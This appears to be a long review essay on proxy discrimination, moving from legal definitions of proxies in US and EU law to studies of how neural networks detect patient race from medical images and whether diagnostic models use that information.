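Hellman, a law professor, thinks usage can't settle which of these definitions is right, because people use the word "proxy" in all of these ways. Besides the statistical definitions, there are historical and intentional ones. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson counts a feature as a proxy if past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does, even if it no longer correlates with the group. The US Supreme Court considered intentions in *Feeney* (1979), a case about a hiring preference for veterans, almost all of whom were men. It held that the preference was not sex discrimination unless legislators had adopted it because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. Our lender's ZIP code is plausibly a proxy on Johnson's account, but not on the Court's.

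Hellman argues that the main question is whether a decision based on the feature should require the same justification as a decision based on race. The answer depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits. In Hellman's view, discrimination requires only that the trait caused the treatment, and the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds tends to demean them. Rejecting graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, expresses much the same thing as rejecting women, so a decision based on attendance there should count as one based on sex. It is less clear that ZIP code should count as race, but Hellman finds it plausible because of the well-known history of redlining, in which lenders refused to serve Black neighbourhoods.

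This approach seems to suit familiar proxies better than learned ones. A combination of 58 census variables has no public meaning, so using it does not seem to express anything about race, even if it correlates with race more strongly than any single variable does.

### What the law requires

Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, apply Tschantz's distinction between capacity and use to EU law. A photograph can reveal skin colour, for example, but a face recognition model might not use that capacity against anyone. They also distinguish simple proxies, which are single variables, from complex ones, which combine several. If a school admitted only boys until a certain year, attendance alone may reveal little about sex, but attendance and age together can identify men exactly.

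Under EU law, treating someone less favourably on grounds of a protected characteristic, even unintentionally, is direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues argue that using a proxy can be direct discrimination if the proxy is "inextricably linked" to the characteristic and significantly influences the outcome. Courts have accepted that pregnancy is inextricably linked to sex. They would probably not accept the same of our lender's ZIP code and race, since white people also live in Eastside, and the EU's top court has declined to presume ethnic origin from country of birth. The lender would more likely face a claim of indirect discrimination, which covers neutral rules that put a group at a particular disadvantage. The closest US categories to direct and indirect discrimination are disparate treatment and disparate impact, respectively.

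| Claim | What it requires | Relevant findings | Can the lender justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | Explicit classification by race, or intent | None of the four proves intent | Rarely |
| Disparate impact (US) | A neutral practice that disproportionately harms a group | Group gap | Yes, by business necessity |
| Direct discrimination through a proxy (EU) | An inextricable link and a significant influence | Recoverable, almost without error, and used | Generally not |
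| Indirect discrimination (EU) | A neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage | Group gap | Yes, if proportionate |

Intent is a serious obstacle in US cases about algorithms. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, describes the case of Derek Mobley, who applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening platform and got none of them. The court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims continue. Even proof that a model uses race might not establish intent. A lender who saw the proof could say that it kept the model for its accuracy, in spite of the effect on Black applicants. Disparate-impact claims don't require proof of intent, although Regulation B no longer recognises them in lending. Swisher would presume discrimination whenever a model's classifications reveal too much about a protected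 characteristic, which would again test for group gaps rather than use.

### Is blindness itself the mistake?

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that no technical property makes a variable a proxy for race. Courts have applied the label to ancestry and geographic location, but not to some hairstyles heavily associated with race. A programmer who claims to have built a race-blind model has also chosen what counts as a proxy, usually without having to defend the choice. The article also objects that features like birthplace and ancestry helped to define race in the first place. In the 1920s, US courts considered caste, religion and birthplace when deciding whether an Indian immigrant was white and therefore eligible for citizenship.

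If this is right, even the split of our lender's score into 4 points and 6 can be disputed. Suppose the employer left Eastside because most of its residents were Black. The 4 points would then also be an effect of race, even though they remain when the model controls for each applicant's race.

Blindness has defenders too. Tschantz discusses the legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole, who hesitate to condemn someone who uses a proxy without knowing it. They think open use of race reinforces hostile attitudes, while a link that nobody has noticed does not. A broad definition of proxies also has consequences that its supporters may not want. A university might favour applicants whose parents didn't attend college in order to admit more Black and Latino students. If any feature associated with race counted as race, that policy could be illegal. (Hellman would allow it, because the preference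 doesn't demean anyone.)

The argument from ignorance defends the lender's character better than it defends the decision. Applicants in Eastside lose the same loans whether or not the lender knows why the ZIP code is useful. The defence also no longer applies once somebody audits the model, and Alexander and Cole themselves call it uncomfortable to reward ignorance. The law professor James Grimmelmann and the epidemiologist Daniel Westreich don't want to discourage employers from examining their models, so if a model has a disparate impact, they would require the employer to explain why it works and show that it isn't merely using its inputs as a stand-in for race.

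### A working definition

Tschantz doubts that anyone can turn proxy discrimination into a precise prohibition, because the definition would either be artificially narrow or rule out almost all classification. Measuring what a model does is a more modest task, and the earlier definition of use is enough for it. Under that definition, a model uses A if changing only its internal information about A would change the decision. As in Datta and colleagues' definition, the information must influence the decision, but here it is located in a network's activations instead of in the text of a program. The definition covers both simple and complex proxies, and it doesn't require anyone to have intended the result.

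A model can use A in this sense without breaking the law or treating anyone wrongly. The definition also works badly when one number carries two kinds of information. Our lender's model has only one input, whether an applicant lives in Eastside. Changing that input moves the prediction by 10 points, and no edit could change what it implies about race without also changing what it implies about the closed employer. To separate the 6 points from the 4, a researcher needs applicants with recorded race and repayment, and a second model trained with race. A large network may store the two kinds of information more separately, but an edit is convincing evidence of use only if it changes one without changing the other.

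## How accurately can models tell race from medical images, and from what cues?

Neural networks can learn to predict a patient's self-reported race from medical images very accurately, although radiologists have generally assumed that nobody can tell race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) showed this in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* by training networks on images labelled with each patient's self-reported race. Researchers still disagree about which cues make the prediction possible.

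Gichoya and colleagues trained these networks specifically to predict race. The networks' accuracy doesn't show whether a model trained to diagnose disease uses the same information.

### The founding study

The main experiments used three collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a private collection from Emory in Atlanta. Together they cover about 209,000 patients and 680,000 images. The team trained standard image-recognition networks to classify the patient in each X-ray as Asian, Black or white. They left out Hispanic patients, whom the collections labelled inconsistently, and groups too small to analyse, such as Native Americans.

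They tested each network on new patients from its own collection and then on the other two collections. They also trained networks to tell Black from white patients in other kinds of image.

| Images | AUROC on the same collection | AUROC on other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | – |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91 | – |
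| Hand X-ray | 0.87 | – |

For chest X-rays, each AUROC compares one racial group with everyone else. The evidence is more limited for some of the other images, such as the hand X-rays, which came from only 691 patients.

The tests on other collections are important because a network could learn quirks of one hospital, such as a marker in the corner of the image, that wouldn't help it in another city. Networks trained on images from a single hospital location or a single type of equipment also did well.

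Jabbour and colleagues had earlier reached an AUROC of only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suggest the score was low because Jabbour's team reused a network trained on other collections and adjusted only the final layers. They couldn't check this without access to the data, but their own result held in three much larger collections.

### Do patients' characteristics explain it?

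Racial groups in these collections differ in average weight and age and in rates of disease, all of which can affect an X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues therefore measured how well these characteristics predict race without the image. Body-mass index gave an AUROC of 0.55. Disease labels gave 0.61 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.57 in CheXpert, and breast density combined with age gave 0.61 for the mammogram patients. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached only 0.65.

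The networks could still identify race when disease status, BMI or age was held fixed. Among X-rays labelled as showing no disease, the AUROC for Black patients was 0.95, about the same as for all X-rays. In the Emory data, it was at least 0.92 in every BMI band. Accuracy was also similar across age groups, which counts against the idea that the networks detect the accumulated effects of hardship on health, since those effects should be clearer in older people.

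Black patients have denser bones on average, so the team capped the brightness of the lightest pixels to remove information about bone density. The model still predicted race with an AUROC of 0.96 in MIMIC-CXR, although the team had no way to check whether some bone remained visible.

These tests are good evidence that models don't tell race from the characteristics as hospitals record them. They are weaker evidence against the same characteristics as they appear in an image, because an X-ray can show details that the records omit. BMI doesn't indicate where a person carries fat, and a disease label doesn't indicate how severe the disease is. Two patients with the same BMI and labels may therefore still look different in ways related to race.

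Training on a version of MIMIC-CXR with an equal distribution of diseases gave an AUROC of 0.75 for Black patients, compared with at least 0.94 after training on the usual data. The article reports the lower figure in a table but doesn't discuss it in the main text. On its own, the drop suggests that disease patterns account for much of the accuracy, but that is hard to reconcile with how well the networks do on patients with no recorded disease. Equalising the distribution may also have meant discarding many images, and a network trained on fewer images would probably do worse whatever cue it used. A control trained on an equally small sample with the original mix of diseases would help to separate these explanations.

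### Why altering the images did not locate the cue

The team next altered the images to see what would make race unpredictable. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reported many of the details.

One set of experiments used a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. A low-pass filter keeps only the broad waves, which carry overall shapes, while a high-pass filter keeps only the fine waves, which carry edges and texture. The team trained and tested new networks on the filtered images. With low-pass filtering, accuracy held up until the images were obviously blurred. With high-pass filtering, it held up even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray.

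The AUROC for Black patients fell gradually with image resolution, from 0.96 at 160 × 160 pixels to 0.63 at 4 × 4. Even the lower figure is a little better than chance, although a 4 × 4 image is only 16 grey squares with no recognisable anatomy.

The team also divided each X-ray into a grid of nine patches. Blanking out any one patch left an AUROC of 0.90 or 0.91 for distinguishing white patients from others. In the earlier version's results, using only one patch gave 0.87 or 0.88 for those in the top row, about 0.81 for those in the middle row, and 0.60 for the bottom centre patch. Gichoya and colleagues write that a single patch was in most cases almost as good as the whole image, but these results support that only for the top row.

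Saliency maps, which colour the regions of an image that most affect a network's output, didn't help identify the cues either. Radiologists found no region that stood out consistently in a sample of the maps. Covering the highlighted regions reduced accuracy, but the AUROC remained at 0.67 or above. Part of that reduction may have nothing to do with race, because the network was trained on complete X-rays but tested on images with a rectangle missing. The same problem affects a test in which Banerjee and colleagues showed such a network only the lungs (AUROC 0.74 for Black patients) or everything except the lungs (0.85).

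Removing part of an image can identify a cue only if the rest of the image doesn't contain the same information. When weak proxies add up, as the lender's ten inputs did, removing one makes little difference. Similarly, if race slightly affects many parts of an X-ray, blanking out one patch will barely reduce the model's accuracy. These experiments therefore show that the information is widespread and repeated, but they don't show what it is.

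Brightness may be one cue, but it can't be the only one. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites earlier work that identified race from a histogram of grey levels alone, which counts how many pixels have each brightness and ignores where they are. A brightness cue would help explain why even a 4 × 4 image retains some information about race, because brightness affects the whole image. But high-pass filtering removes an image's overall brightness, and the networks still predicted race accurately from what was left.

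### How the hospital took the picture

Hospitals take frontal chest X-rays mainly in two views. In a posteroanterior (PA) view, the beam passes from the patient's back to a detector at the chest. In an anteroposterior (AP) view, it passes from front to back, which is easier for patients who can't stand. Aslani and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors*, point out that the view therefore indicates how ill someone is. They criticise COVID-19 studies for ignoring the possibility that a model was distinguishing views instead of detecting disease.

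*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that technical choices made in taking an X-ray affect models' predictions of race. Sutariya and Petersen describe the X-ray view as a major contributor. Lotter also reported that correcting for these factors reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency to miss disease more often in some groups than in others.

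This weakens one of Gichoya and colleagues' arguments. They note that in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, hospitals imaged all patients in the same locations and with the same processes, "presumably independently of race". But one department may use the AP view for a patient from intensive care and the PA view for someone who walked in. If race is related to how patients reach the X-ray room, the view will carry information about race. If that relationship is similar across the United States, a network that learns it in Boston can also use it in Atlanta. Testing on other hospitals therefore rules out only cues that those hospitals don't share.

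However, the view alone can't explain an AUROC of 0.98, because the share of patients with an AP view would then have to differ by 96 percentage points between the groups being compared.

In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to look for other differences. It uses AI models to describe small samples from two sets of X-rays, then proposes differences between the sets. Another model scores how well each proposed difference matches every image, and the system ranks the differences by the gap between the two sets' average scores.

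The researchers trained a classifier on 15,000 X-rays, with equal numbers from white, Asian and Black patients. It was right about 75% of the time. They then compared the X-rays it confidently classified as white with those it confidently classified as Asian. Several of the top differences for the white set involved medical devices, such as the position of an implanted drug port's tip. Seven of the top ten for the Asian set described normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs.

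Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological confounders largely drive the prediction of race, but their experiment doesn't establish this because they never removed devices or matched patients on illness to see whether the classifier got worse. They also take the normal findings to mean that models underdiagnose Asian patients, but the Asian patients in the sample may have been healthier. The system is also unreliable, as its top answer scored 47% on a benchmark of 57 pairs of image sets with known differences. The list is most useful as a source of hypotheses. Devices are a plausible cue because sicker patients have more of them.

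### Cues outside the heart and lungs

*An investigation into the causes of race bias* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) came closer to locating a cue. It used MRI heart scans of 218 Black and 218 white UK Biobank volunteers, matched on age and sex. All the scans came from one scanner model at one site, so differences between hospitals can't explain the results. A network trained on the full images identified race with 96% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

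Lee and colleagues then trained new networks on altered scans. Accuracy fell to 55% when they cropped the images tightly around the heart, but was still 91% when they blurred only the heart. Saliency maps were consistent with this result. The network relied most on parts of the body outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin, in 42% of the test images, and on the heart in only 6%. In another 50%, the strongest region was an artefact of the scan. Some artefacts are faint copies of the skin and fat layers, so the artefact category may overlap with the category for regions outside the heart.

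Body fat is a likely cue in these scans, although the study didn't test it separately. The Black volunteers had a higher average BMI (28.6, compared with 26.9), and the researchers hadn't matched participants by BMI.

The 55% accuracy doesn't prove that the heart contains almost no information about race, because a better model or more data might do better. A network trained only on experts' hand-drawn outlines of the heart chambers reached 74%. The outlines may have helped because they showed where the heart lay in the frame, which cropping hides. Or the cropped scans of only 352 people may have been too few for a network to learn subtle differences.

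The same study shows that a model can encode race without learning to distinguish racial groups. Lee and colleagues trained models to outline the heart, then tested whether a simple classifier could predict race from their activations. The classifier was correct about 95% of the time, even when the outlining model had trained only on Black people or only on white people. A model trained on one group had no examples of another to compare it with, so it must have kept information about race along with other visual detail.

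Cropping had much less effect with chest X-rays. Sutariya and Petersen trained networks to diagnose 11 conditions in MIMIC-CXR, then froze all but the final layer and trained a new final layer to predict race. They compared unaltered X-rays with three kinds of preprocessing: masking everything except the lungs and a margin around them, cropping to a rectangle around the lungs, and evening out local contrast.

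| Preprocessing | Race AUROC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUROC, CheXpert | Diagnostic AUROC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Lung masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 |
| Lung cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Contrast adjustment | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.738 |

These values measure how well the diagnostic networks encode race, so they are unsurprisingly far below the 0.98 of networks trained to predict it. They are also below the 0.86 for Black patients that Banerjee and colleagues obtained from a frozen diagnostic network. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal views and one image per patient, and they gave each racial group a similar mix of diseases in the MIMIC-CXR test set. Any of these choices could have lowered the AUROC.

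The authors recommend cropping because it reduced the encoding of race on CheXpert with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. But it made no difference on MIMIC-CXR, and even on CheXpert most of the encoding remained. Masking reduced encoding further but didn't narrow the average gap in diagnostic accuracy between racial groups, which was 0.079 with masking and 0.078 without. Contrast adjustment had no clear effect, so if grey levels are an important cue, this method doesn't remove it.

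### How far do confounders explain the result?

Gichoya and colleagues couldn't identify any specific feature of the images that explained the accuracy, and no single feature has been found since. They accepted that a combination of features might be partly responsible, and later work has made this more likely. The combination they tested covered only age, sex, disease and build. It left out the imaging view, medical devices and the distribution of body fat, and there is now some evidence that models use each of these.

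It seems most plausible that models use many cues, and that the mix differs between types of image. Some cues would come from how hospitals treat and photograph people, and others from people's bodies. A bodily cue need not be a fixed biological difference between races, since diet, income and past medical care all affect the body. I expect that no single correction would stop models from predicting race.

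A stronger test would match patients of different races on imaging view, equipment, severity of illness and body composition, and train a network to predict race from their images. A second network, trained on the same number of unmatched patients, would show how much the matching reduced accuracy. None of these studies ran that comparison.

### A cue in the measuring device

Researchers have had more success with vital signs, which are simpler than medical images. In *Bias in vital signs*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) tried to predict race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen during patients' first 24 hours in US intensive care units. They compared 844 Black patients with 844 white patients, matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Their best-tuned model reached an AUROC of 0.74, and 0.78 in a smaller sample with exactly matched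 ages.

A method that estimates each input's contribution to a prediction pointed to oxygen readings from pulse oximeters. These devices shine light through the skin, and earlier research had found that skin colour affects their readings. Velichkovska and colleagues compared them with oxygen readings that the hospitals had taken from the same patients through a line in an artery, which avoids the skin. A model using heart rate, breathing rate and the pulse oximeter readings predicted race with an AUROC of 0.72. The AUROC was 0.60 when arterial readings replaced the oximeter's.

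Blood pressure predicted race about equally well whether it was measured with a cuff (0.64) or an arterial line (0.63). How often staff took measurements was a weak predictor (0.57).

The oximeter comparison is more convincing than most of the evidence about X-rays because it changes the suspected cue while keeping the patients the same. But oximeter readings don't explain everything, since a model given only arterial measurements of oxygen and blood pressure still reached 0.64. The authors suggest that the severity scores used for matching may be less accurate for some groups, or that doctors may decide differently which patients in each group receive an arterial line.

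### Can radiologists see what the models detect?

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three radiologists with CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays paired with their written reports. The study used 480 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, with equal numbers in each category of sex, age and race. The radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, judged all three attributes from the images. The researchers trained a linear probe on CheXzero's activations to predict the same attributes.

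The probe identified women with an AUROC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race, so they can't be relied on to notice if a model is responding to race. But the comparison favours the model, since the probe learned from labelled examples and the radiologists had no practice or feedback. It shows that experts don't normally learn to recognise race from X-rays, but they might be able to with training.

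Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero's diagnoses with those of radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better for three conditions, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94, but the rate at which it missed disease differed more between demographic groups than theirs did. In MIMIC-CXR, it wrongly labelled women, younger adults and Black patients as healthy more often than others, and more often still for some combinations of these groups, such as Black women. The rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

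The model also tended to raise fewer false alarms in groups where it missed more disease. Using the same cut-off for every group would produce this pattern if the model gave some groups lower disease scores on average, perhaps because fewer of their members were ill. The gaps could therefore arise even if the model did not use the patient's race, sex or age.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the encoded information might drive the gaps, but their results for sex show why this needs separate evidence. The radiologists could usually tell men from women, yet their error rates for men and women differed less than CheXzero's did. Recognising an attribute evidently doesn't have to produce a large gap, so finding out whether diagnostic models use race requires experiments on those models.

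## Do diagnostic models use the race information they encode?

Gichoya and colleagues froze a network trained to diagnose disease, fitted a new final layer to its activations, and found that the new layer could predict race. They concluded that diagnostic models risk relying on race in their decisions. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning that much of the later research has followed: a model encodes race, the encoded information biases its diagnoses, and the biased diagnoses produce gaps between groups. The step from encoding to biased diagnoses has had the least direct testing.

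### What a probe can't distinguish

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, argue that a probe can succeed even when the model ignores race. They describe three ways a diagnosis and an attribute can be related inside a network. In scenario A, the features used for diagnosis are useless for predicting race, so a probe fails. In scenario B, both predictions use the same features with different weights, so a probe succeeds even though knowing one prediction doesn't help with the other. In scenario C, a probe also succeeds, but the two predictions are correlated, so a model that separates ill patients from healthy ones also partly separates the racial groups.

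A diagnostic network could encode race without using it, just as the toy lender's second model ignored the store card. Suppose its last layer holds two numbers for each X-ray. The first is 1 if there is fluid around the lungs and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the patient is Black and 0 if the patient is white. If the network computes its score as 10 times the first number, it doesn't use race, even though a probe can read race from the second.

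Real networks rarely store information this separately. Suppose the layer instead holds the sum and the difference of those two numbers. A score of 5 times the sum plus 5 times the difference still equals 10 times the first number, so it still doesn't use race. A probe can subtract the difference from the sum and predict race perfectly. This is scenario B. If the score were 10 times the sum alone, every Black patient would get 10 extra points, but the probe's AUROC would still be 1. The probe gives the same result for both models because it replaces the diagnostic layer, and the models differ only in that layer's weights.

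Glocker and colleagues tested the probe on networks that had little or no opportunity to learn about race. They used the CheXpert X-rays from Stanford and measured how well a new final layer could distinguish Black patients from others. The AUROC was 0.78 for a diagnostic network trained on all patients, 0.79 for one trained only on white patients, and 0.78 for a network trained only on ordinary photographs. Even a network with random weights gave 0.67.

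Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a medical test that catches every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms. Their controls show that information about race can reach the activations even if the network has learned nothing about race. The controls don't rule out that a diagnostic layer would use this information, since a layer trained on the photograph network's features could still put weight on those that separate the groups.

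Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, made a similar comparison with mammograms from 23,057 women. They trained networks to sort breasts into four grades of density, from mostly fatty to extremely dense. A separate network trained to tell Black women from white women reached an AUROC of 0.95. Probes for race on the density networks reached 0.81 when the network had trained only on Black women, 0.83 when it had trained only on white women and 0.79 when it had trained on both. Training on both groups evidently didn't make the network encode race more strongly.

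The density grades are better evidence about whether the networks use race. A network trained only on Black women's mammograms can't have learned to treat the races differently, but it graded white women's mammograms correctly 82.5% of the time. The network trained on both groups, with about twice as much data, was correct 83.0% of the time. Both were also about 82% accurate for Asian women, none of whom were in the training data. If the second network used race, doing so improved its accuracy very little.

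### Matching patients and adding tasks

Glocker and colleagues also looked for signs that a network trained on chest X-rays used race information in its diagnoses. They examined its outputs for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and "no finding" (the X-ray shows no disease). A false positive for "no finding" means that the network classified an ill patient as healthy.

Glocker and colleagues chose a single cut-off that gave a false positive rate of 20% over all patients. In MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, the rate for "no finding" was 25% for Black patients and 19% for white patients. But the Black patients were younger on average and had different rates of disease, so the researchers drew new test sets in which the racial groups were equally large and similar in age and disease. On these sets, the MIMIC-CXR rates were 21% for Black patients and 20% for white patients, and the gap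 in CheXpert disappeared.

Most of this gap therefore seems to come from the mix of patients in each group. For pleural effusion, though, matching didn't remove the gap. In the matched CheXpert test set, the model found 72% of effusions in Black patients and 78% in white patients, and its AUROC was also lower for Black patients. Even this doesn't prove that the model uses race information. Glocker and colleagues suggest that label errors could also cause the gap, for instance if doctors misdiagnose some groups more often, and resampling can't correct those errors.

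Their next test trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. If race helps with diagnosis, forcing the network to represent it should improve the diagnoses. But diagnostic AUROC stayed about the same, at 0.86 for both diagnostic outputs in CheXpert compared with 0.87 before. The original network might already have had all the race information it needed, which would also explain this result. Glocker and colleagues answer that the original can't have encoded race as strongly as the joint network, which predicted race much better than a probe on the original did, by about 0.17 in average AUROC.

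However, the joint network had a larger racial gap in detecting effusions in MIMIC-CXR. The original network found 79% of effusions in Black patients and 84% in white patients, a gap of 5 points, while the joint network found 74% and 86%, a gap of 12. Effusions are less common among the Black patients in this collection, so a network that used race would tend to give them lower scores. This was one training run, and the gap grew much less in CheXpert, but the result shows that stronger encoding of race can change who gets a diagnosis even when AUROC stays the same.

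Finally, they looked for the directions in which the activations varied most between patients. In the joint network, the direction with the most variation separated men from women, the second separated ill from healthy patients, and the third and fourth mainly separated racial groups. These directions are at right angles, which fits scenario B. However, the distribution of effusion scores still differed between Black and white patients. A diagnostic layer can also put weight on several directions at once, so the model could still use race even though the directions are at right angles. Glocker and colleagues report no strong evidence that the models use race, but warn that their methods could miss a weak effect.

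### Changing how strongly a network encodes an attribute

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, went further by deliberately varying the encoding. They define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes a model less fair without making it considerably more accurate. This is narrower than any use of the attribute, because age, for example, can be legitimate evidence about a disease. Their test works as follows:

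1. Add a second output to the diagnostic network that predicts the attribute, and train both outputs together.
2. Multiply the second output's influence on training by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the network encode the attribute more strongly, and a negative one makes it encode the attribute less.
3. Train networks with 25 different factors and five random starting points for each, 125 in total. Use a probe to measure how strongly each one encodes the attribute, and measure how much its error rates differ between groups.
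4. Set aside the networks with poor diagnostic accuracy and calculate the rank correlation between encoding and the gap in error rates. A significant correlation indicates a shortcut.

Brown and colleagues first tried the test on age and pleural effusion, using X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Patients with an effusion were about three years older than the others, and networks that encoded age more strongly had slightly larger age gaps (a correlation of 0.22). They then removed some training images to widen the age difference to 11 years, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages instead, they found no significant correlation.

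In these experiments, networks that encoded age equally well could have almost no gap in error rates across ages or a very large one, depending on the training data. Among networks whose probes predicted age to within about nine years on average, error rates changed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and by 47% after training on the skewed data.

Brown and colleagues did find a shortcut for race. They trained networks on CheXpert to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Networks that encoded race more strongly had larger differences in error rates between Black and white patients (correlation 0.47). Some of the networks with smaller differences were just as accurate as the original network.

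They also tested a model that diagnoses skin conditions. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it missed acne more often in older patients. Changing the encoding of age had no clear effect on this gap (a correlation of 0.18, p = 0.07), so the test didn't clearly show that the model used age as a shortcut. The gap may instead arise because acne looks different in older people or because their labels are less reliable. But 0.18 is not much smaller than the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, so a weak shortcut is still possible.

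The test comes closer to the definition of use than a probe does, because it changes the encoding and observes the effect. But it compares many newly trained networks, so it gives better evidence about a training procedure than about a particular finished model. It doesn't measure how much a model relies on the attribute. Training a network to hide race could also weaken signs of disease that correlate with race, which might itself change the gap.

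### Do corrections work at other hospitals?

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar relationship in networks trained on MIMIC-CXR with different settings. Networks that encoded race more strongly had larger racial gaps in the share of effusions they missed, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation between how strongly networks encoded age and their age gap for "no finding" was 0.82. The study didn't deliberately vary the encoding, so some other effect of the settings may have increased both the encoding and the gap.

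Yang and colleagues then tried several corrections. Some gave under-represented groups more weight in training, and others trained the network to hide the attribute. On new patients from the same hospital, these methods could close gaps with little loss of AUROC. For cardiomegaly, the uncorrected networks had a gap of 20 percentage points between patients under 40 and those over 80. However, for "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual rates of disease.

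Fairness at the first hospital did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. The researchers tested the networks on five other collections and looked at 16 combinations of a diagnosis and an attribute. In five of the 16, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps at the new sites, and in three more the correlation was positive but weak. A developer with only the Boston data would have done better to choose the network that encoded the attribute least than the one with the smallest gap. The evidence for this is weaker for race than for age or sex, because only one of the five other collections, CheXpert, records race.

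Reducing the race information a model encodes doesn't always narrow the racial gap in its performance by much. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) trained networks on X-rays that they had randomly rotated, stretched, shrunk and warped. The distortions lowered the AUROC for detecting race by about 17%, and for Black patients it fell from 0.95 to 0.83. In diagnostic networks trained on distorted images, the racial disparity in error rates fell by 5.45%, from 0.055 to 0.052, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The disparity in AUROC between age groups rose from 0.114 to 0.125. The racial gap barely changed even though race became much harder to detect, which suggests that race information wasn't the gap's main cause.

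### Removing race from the activations

Kim and colleagues removed information about race from image networks' activations and measured how much worse the diagnoses became. They used six networks that had not trained on MIMIC-CXR to compute activations for its 230,697 frontal X-rays, then trained logistic regressions on those activations to detect ten findings, such as pleural effusion and pneumonia.

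Their method of erasure is residualization. For each activation, a linear regression predicts its value from the attribute, and the researchers subtract the prediction. With a two-valued attribute, the prediction is essentially the group's average. If an activation averages 0.6 for Black patients and 0.2 for white patients, for instance, subtracting those averages leaves both groups with an average of 0. Kim and colleagues then trained a new logistic regression on the remainder and calculated

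dependence = AUROC with the original activations − AUROC with the residualized activations

They did this for 24 attributes: age, sex, race, body-mass index and 20 diagnoses from hospital records. With ten findings and six networks, this gave 1,440 measurements. The table gives averages for some of the attributes.

| Attribute | AUROC of a probe for the attribute | Fall in diagnostic AUROC after removal |
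|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.830 | 0.0015 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.011 |
| Anaemia | 0.672 | 0.009 |

The networks encoded race more strongly than heart failure, but removing heart failure information reduced accuracy twelve times as much as removing race information. Kim and colleagues used odds ratios to measure how closely each attribute was associated with the finding. This association explained 51% of the variation in how much the networks depended on an attribute, and encoding strength explained less than one additional percentage point.

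Race fits this pattern less well than most attributes. Its average association with the findings was about as strong as age's, yet removing age lowered performance by 0.012, eight times as much as removing race did. Kim and colleagues explain that race was associated with only a few of the findings, largely because some illnesses are more common in some groups. The activations still contain signs of those illnesses after race is removed, so the new logistic regression can use those signs instead.

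Because Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier each time, dependence measures whether a classifier needs race, not whether the original one used it. Residualization can also remove information about disease. If effusions are less common among Black patients, the activations that respond to fluid will have a lower average for them, and the subtraction will remove that difference too. Kim and colleagues describe dependence as an association, not a causal effect.

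A model can also use race in a way that matters to patients but barely changes its AUROC. For example, suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve among healthy patients and the same curve, shifted upwards, among ill patients, with an AUROC of 0.83 and a false positive rate of 20%. If the model added a fifth of a standard deviation to the scores of a racial group that makes up 20% of patients, the AUROC over all patients would fall by less than 0.001, because few pairs of patients would change order. But the false positive rate in that group would rise from 20% to 26%. A drop of 0.0015 in AUROC therefore shows that race contributes little to accuracy, but race could still noticeably affect who gets a positive result.

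After residualization, a small neural network could still predict race from the activations with an AUROC of 0.91. A logistic regression can use little of this remaining information, since it computes a weighted sum and the groups now have the same average on every activation. A more flexible model could use more, so Kim and colleagues also erased five of the attributes with a nonlinear method. Race and sex still mattered least, but heart failure now mattered only about five times as much as they did.

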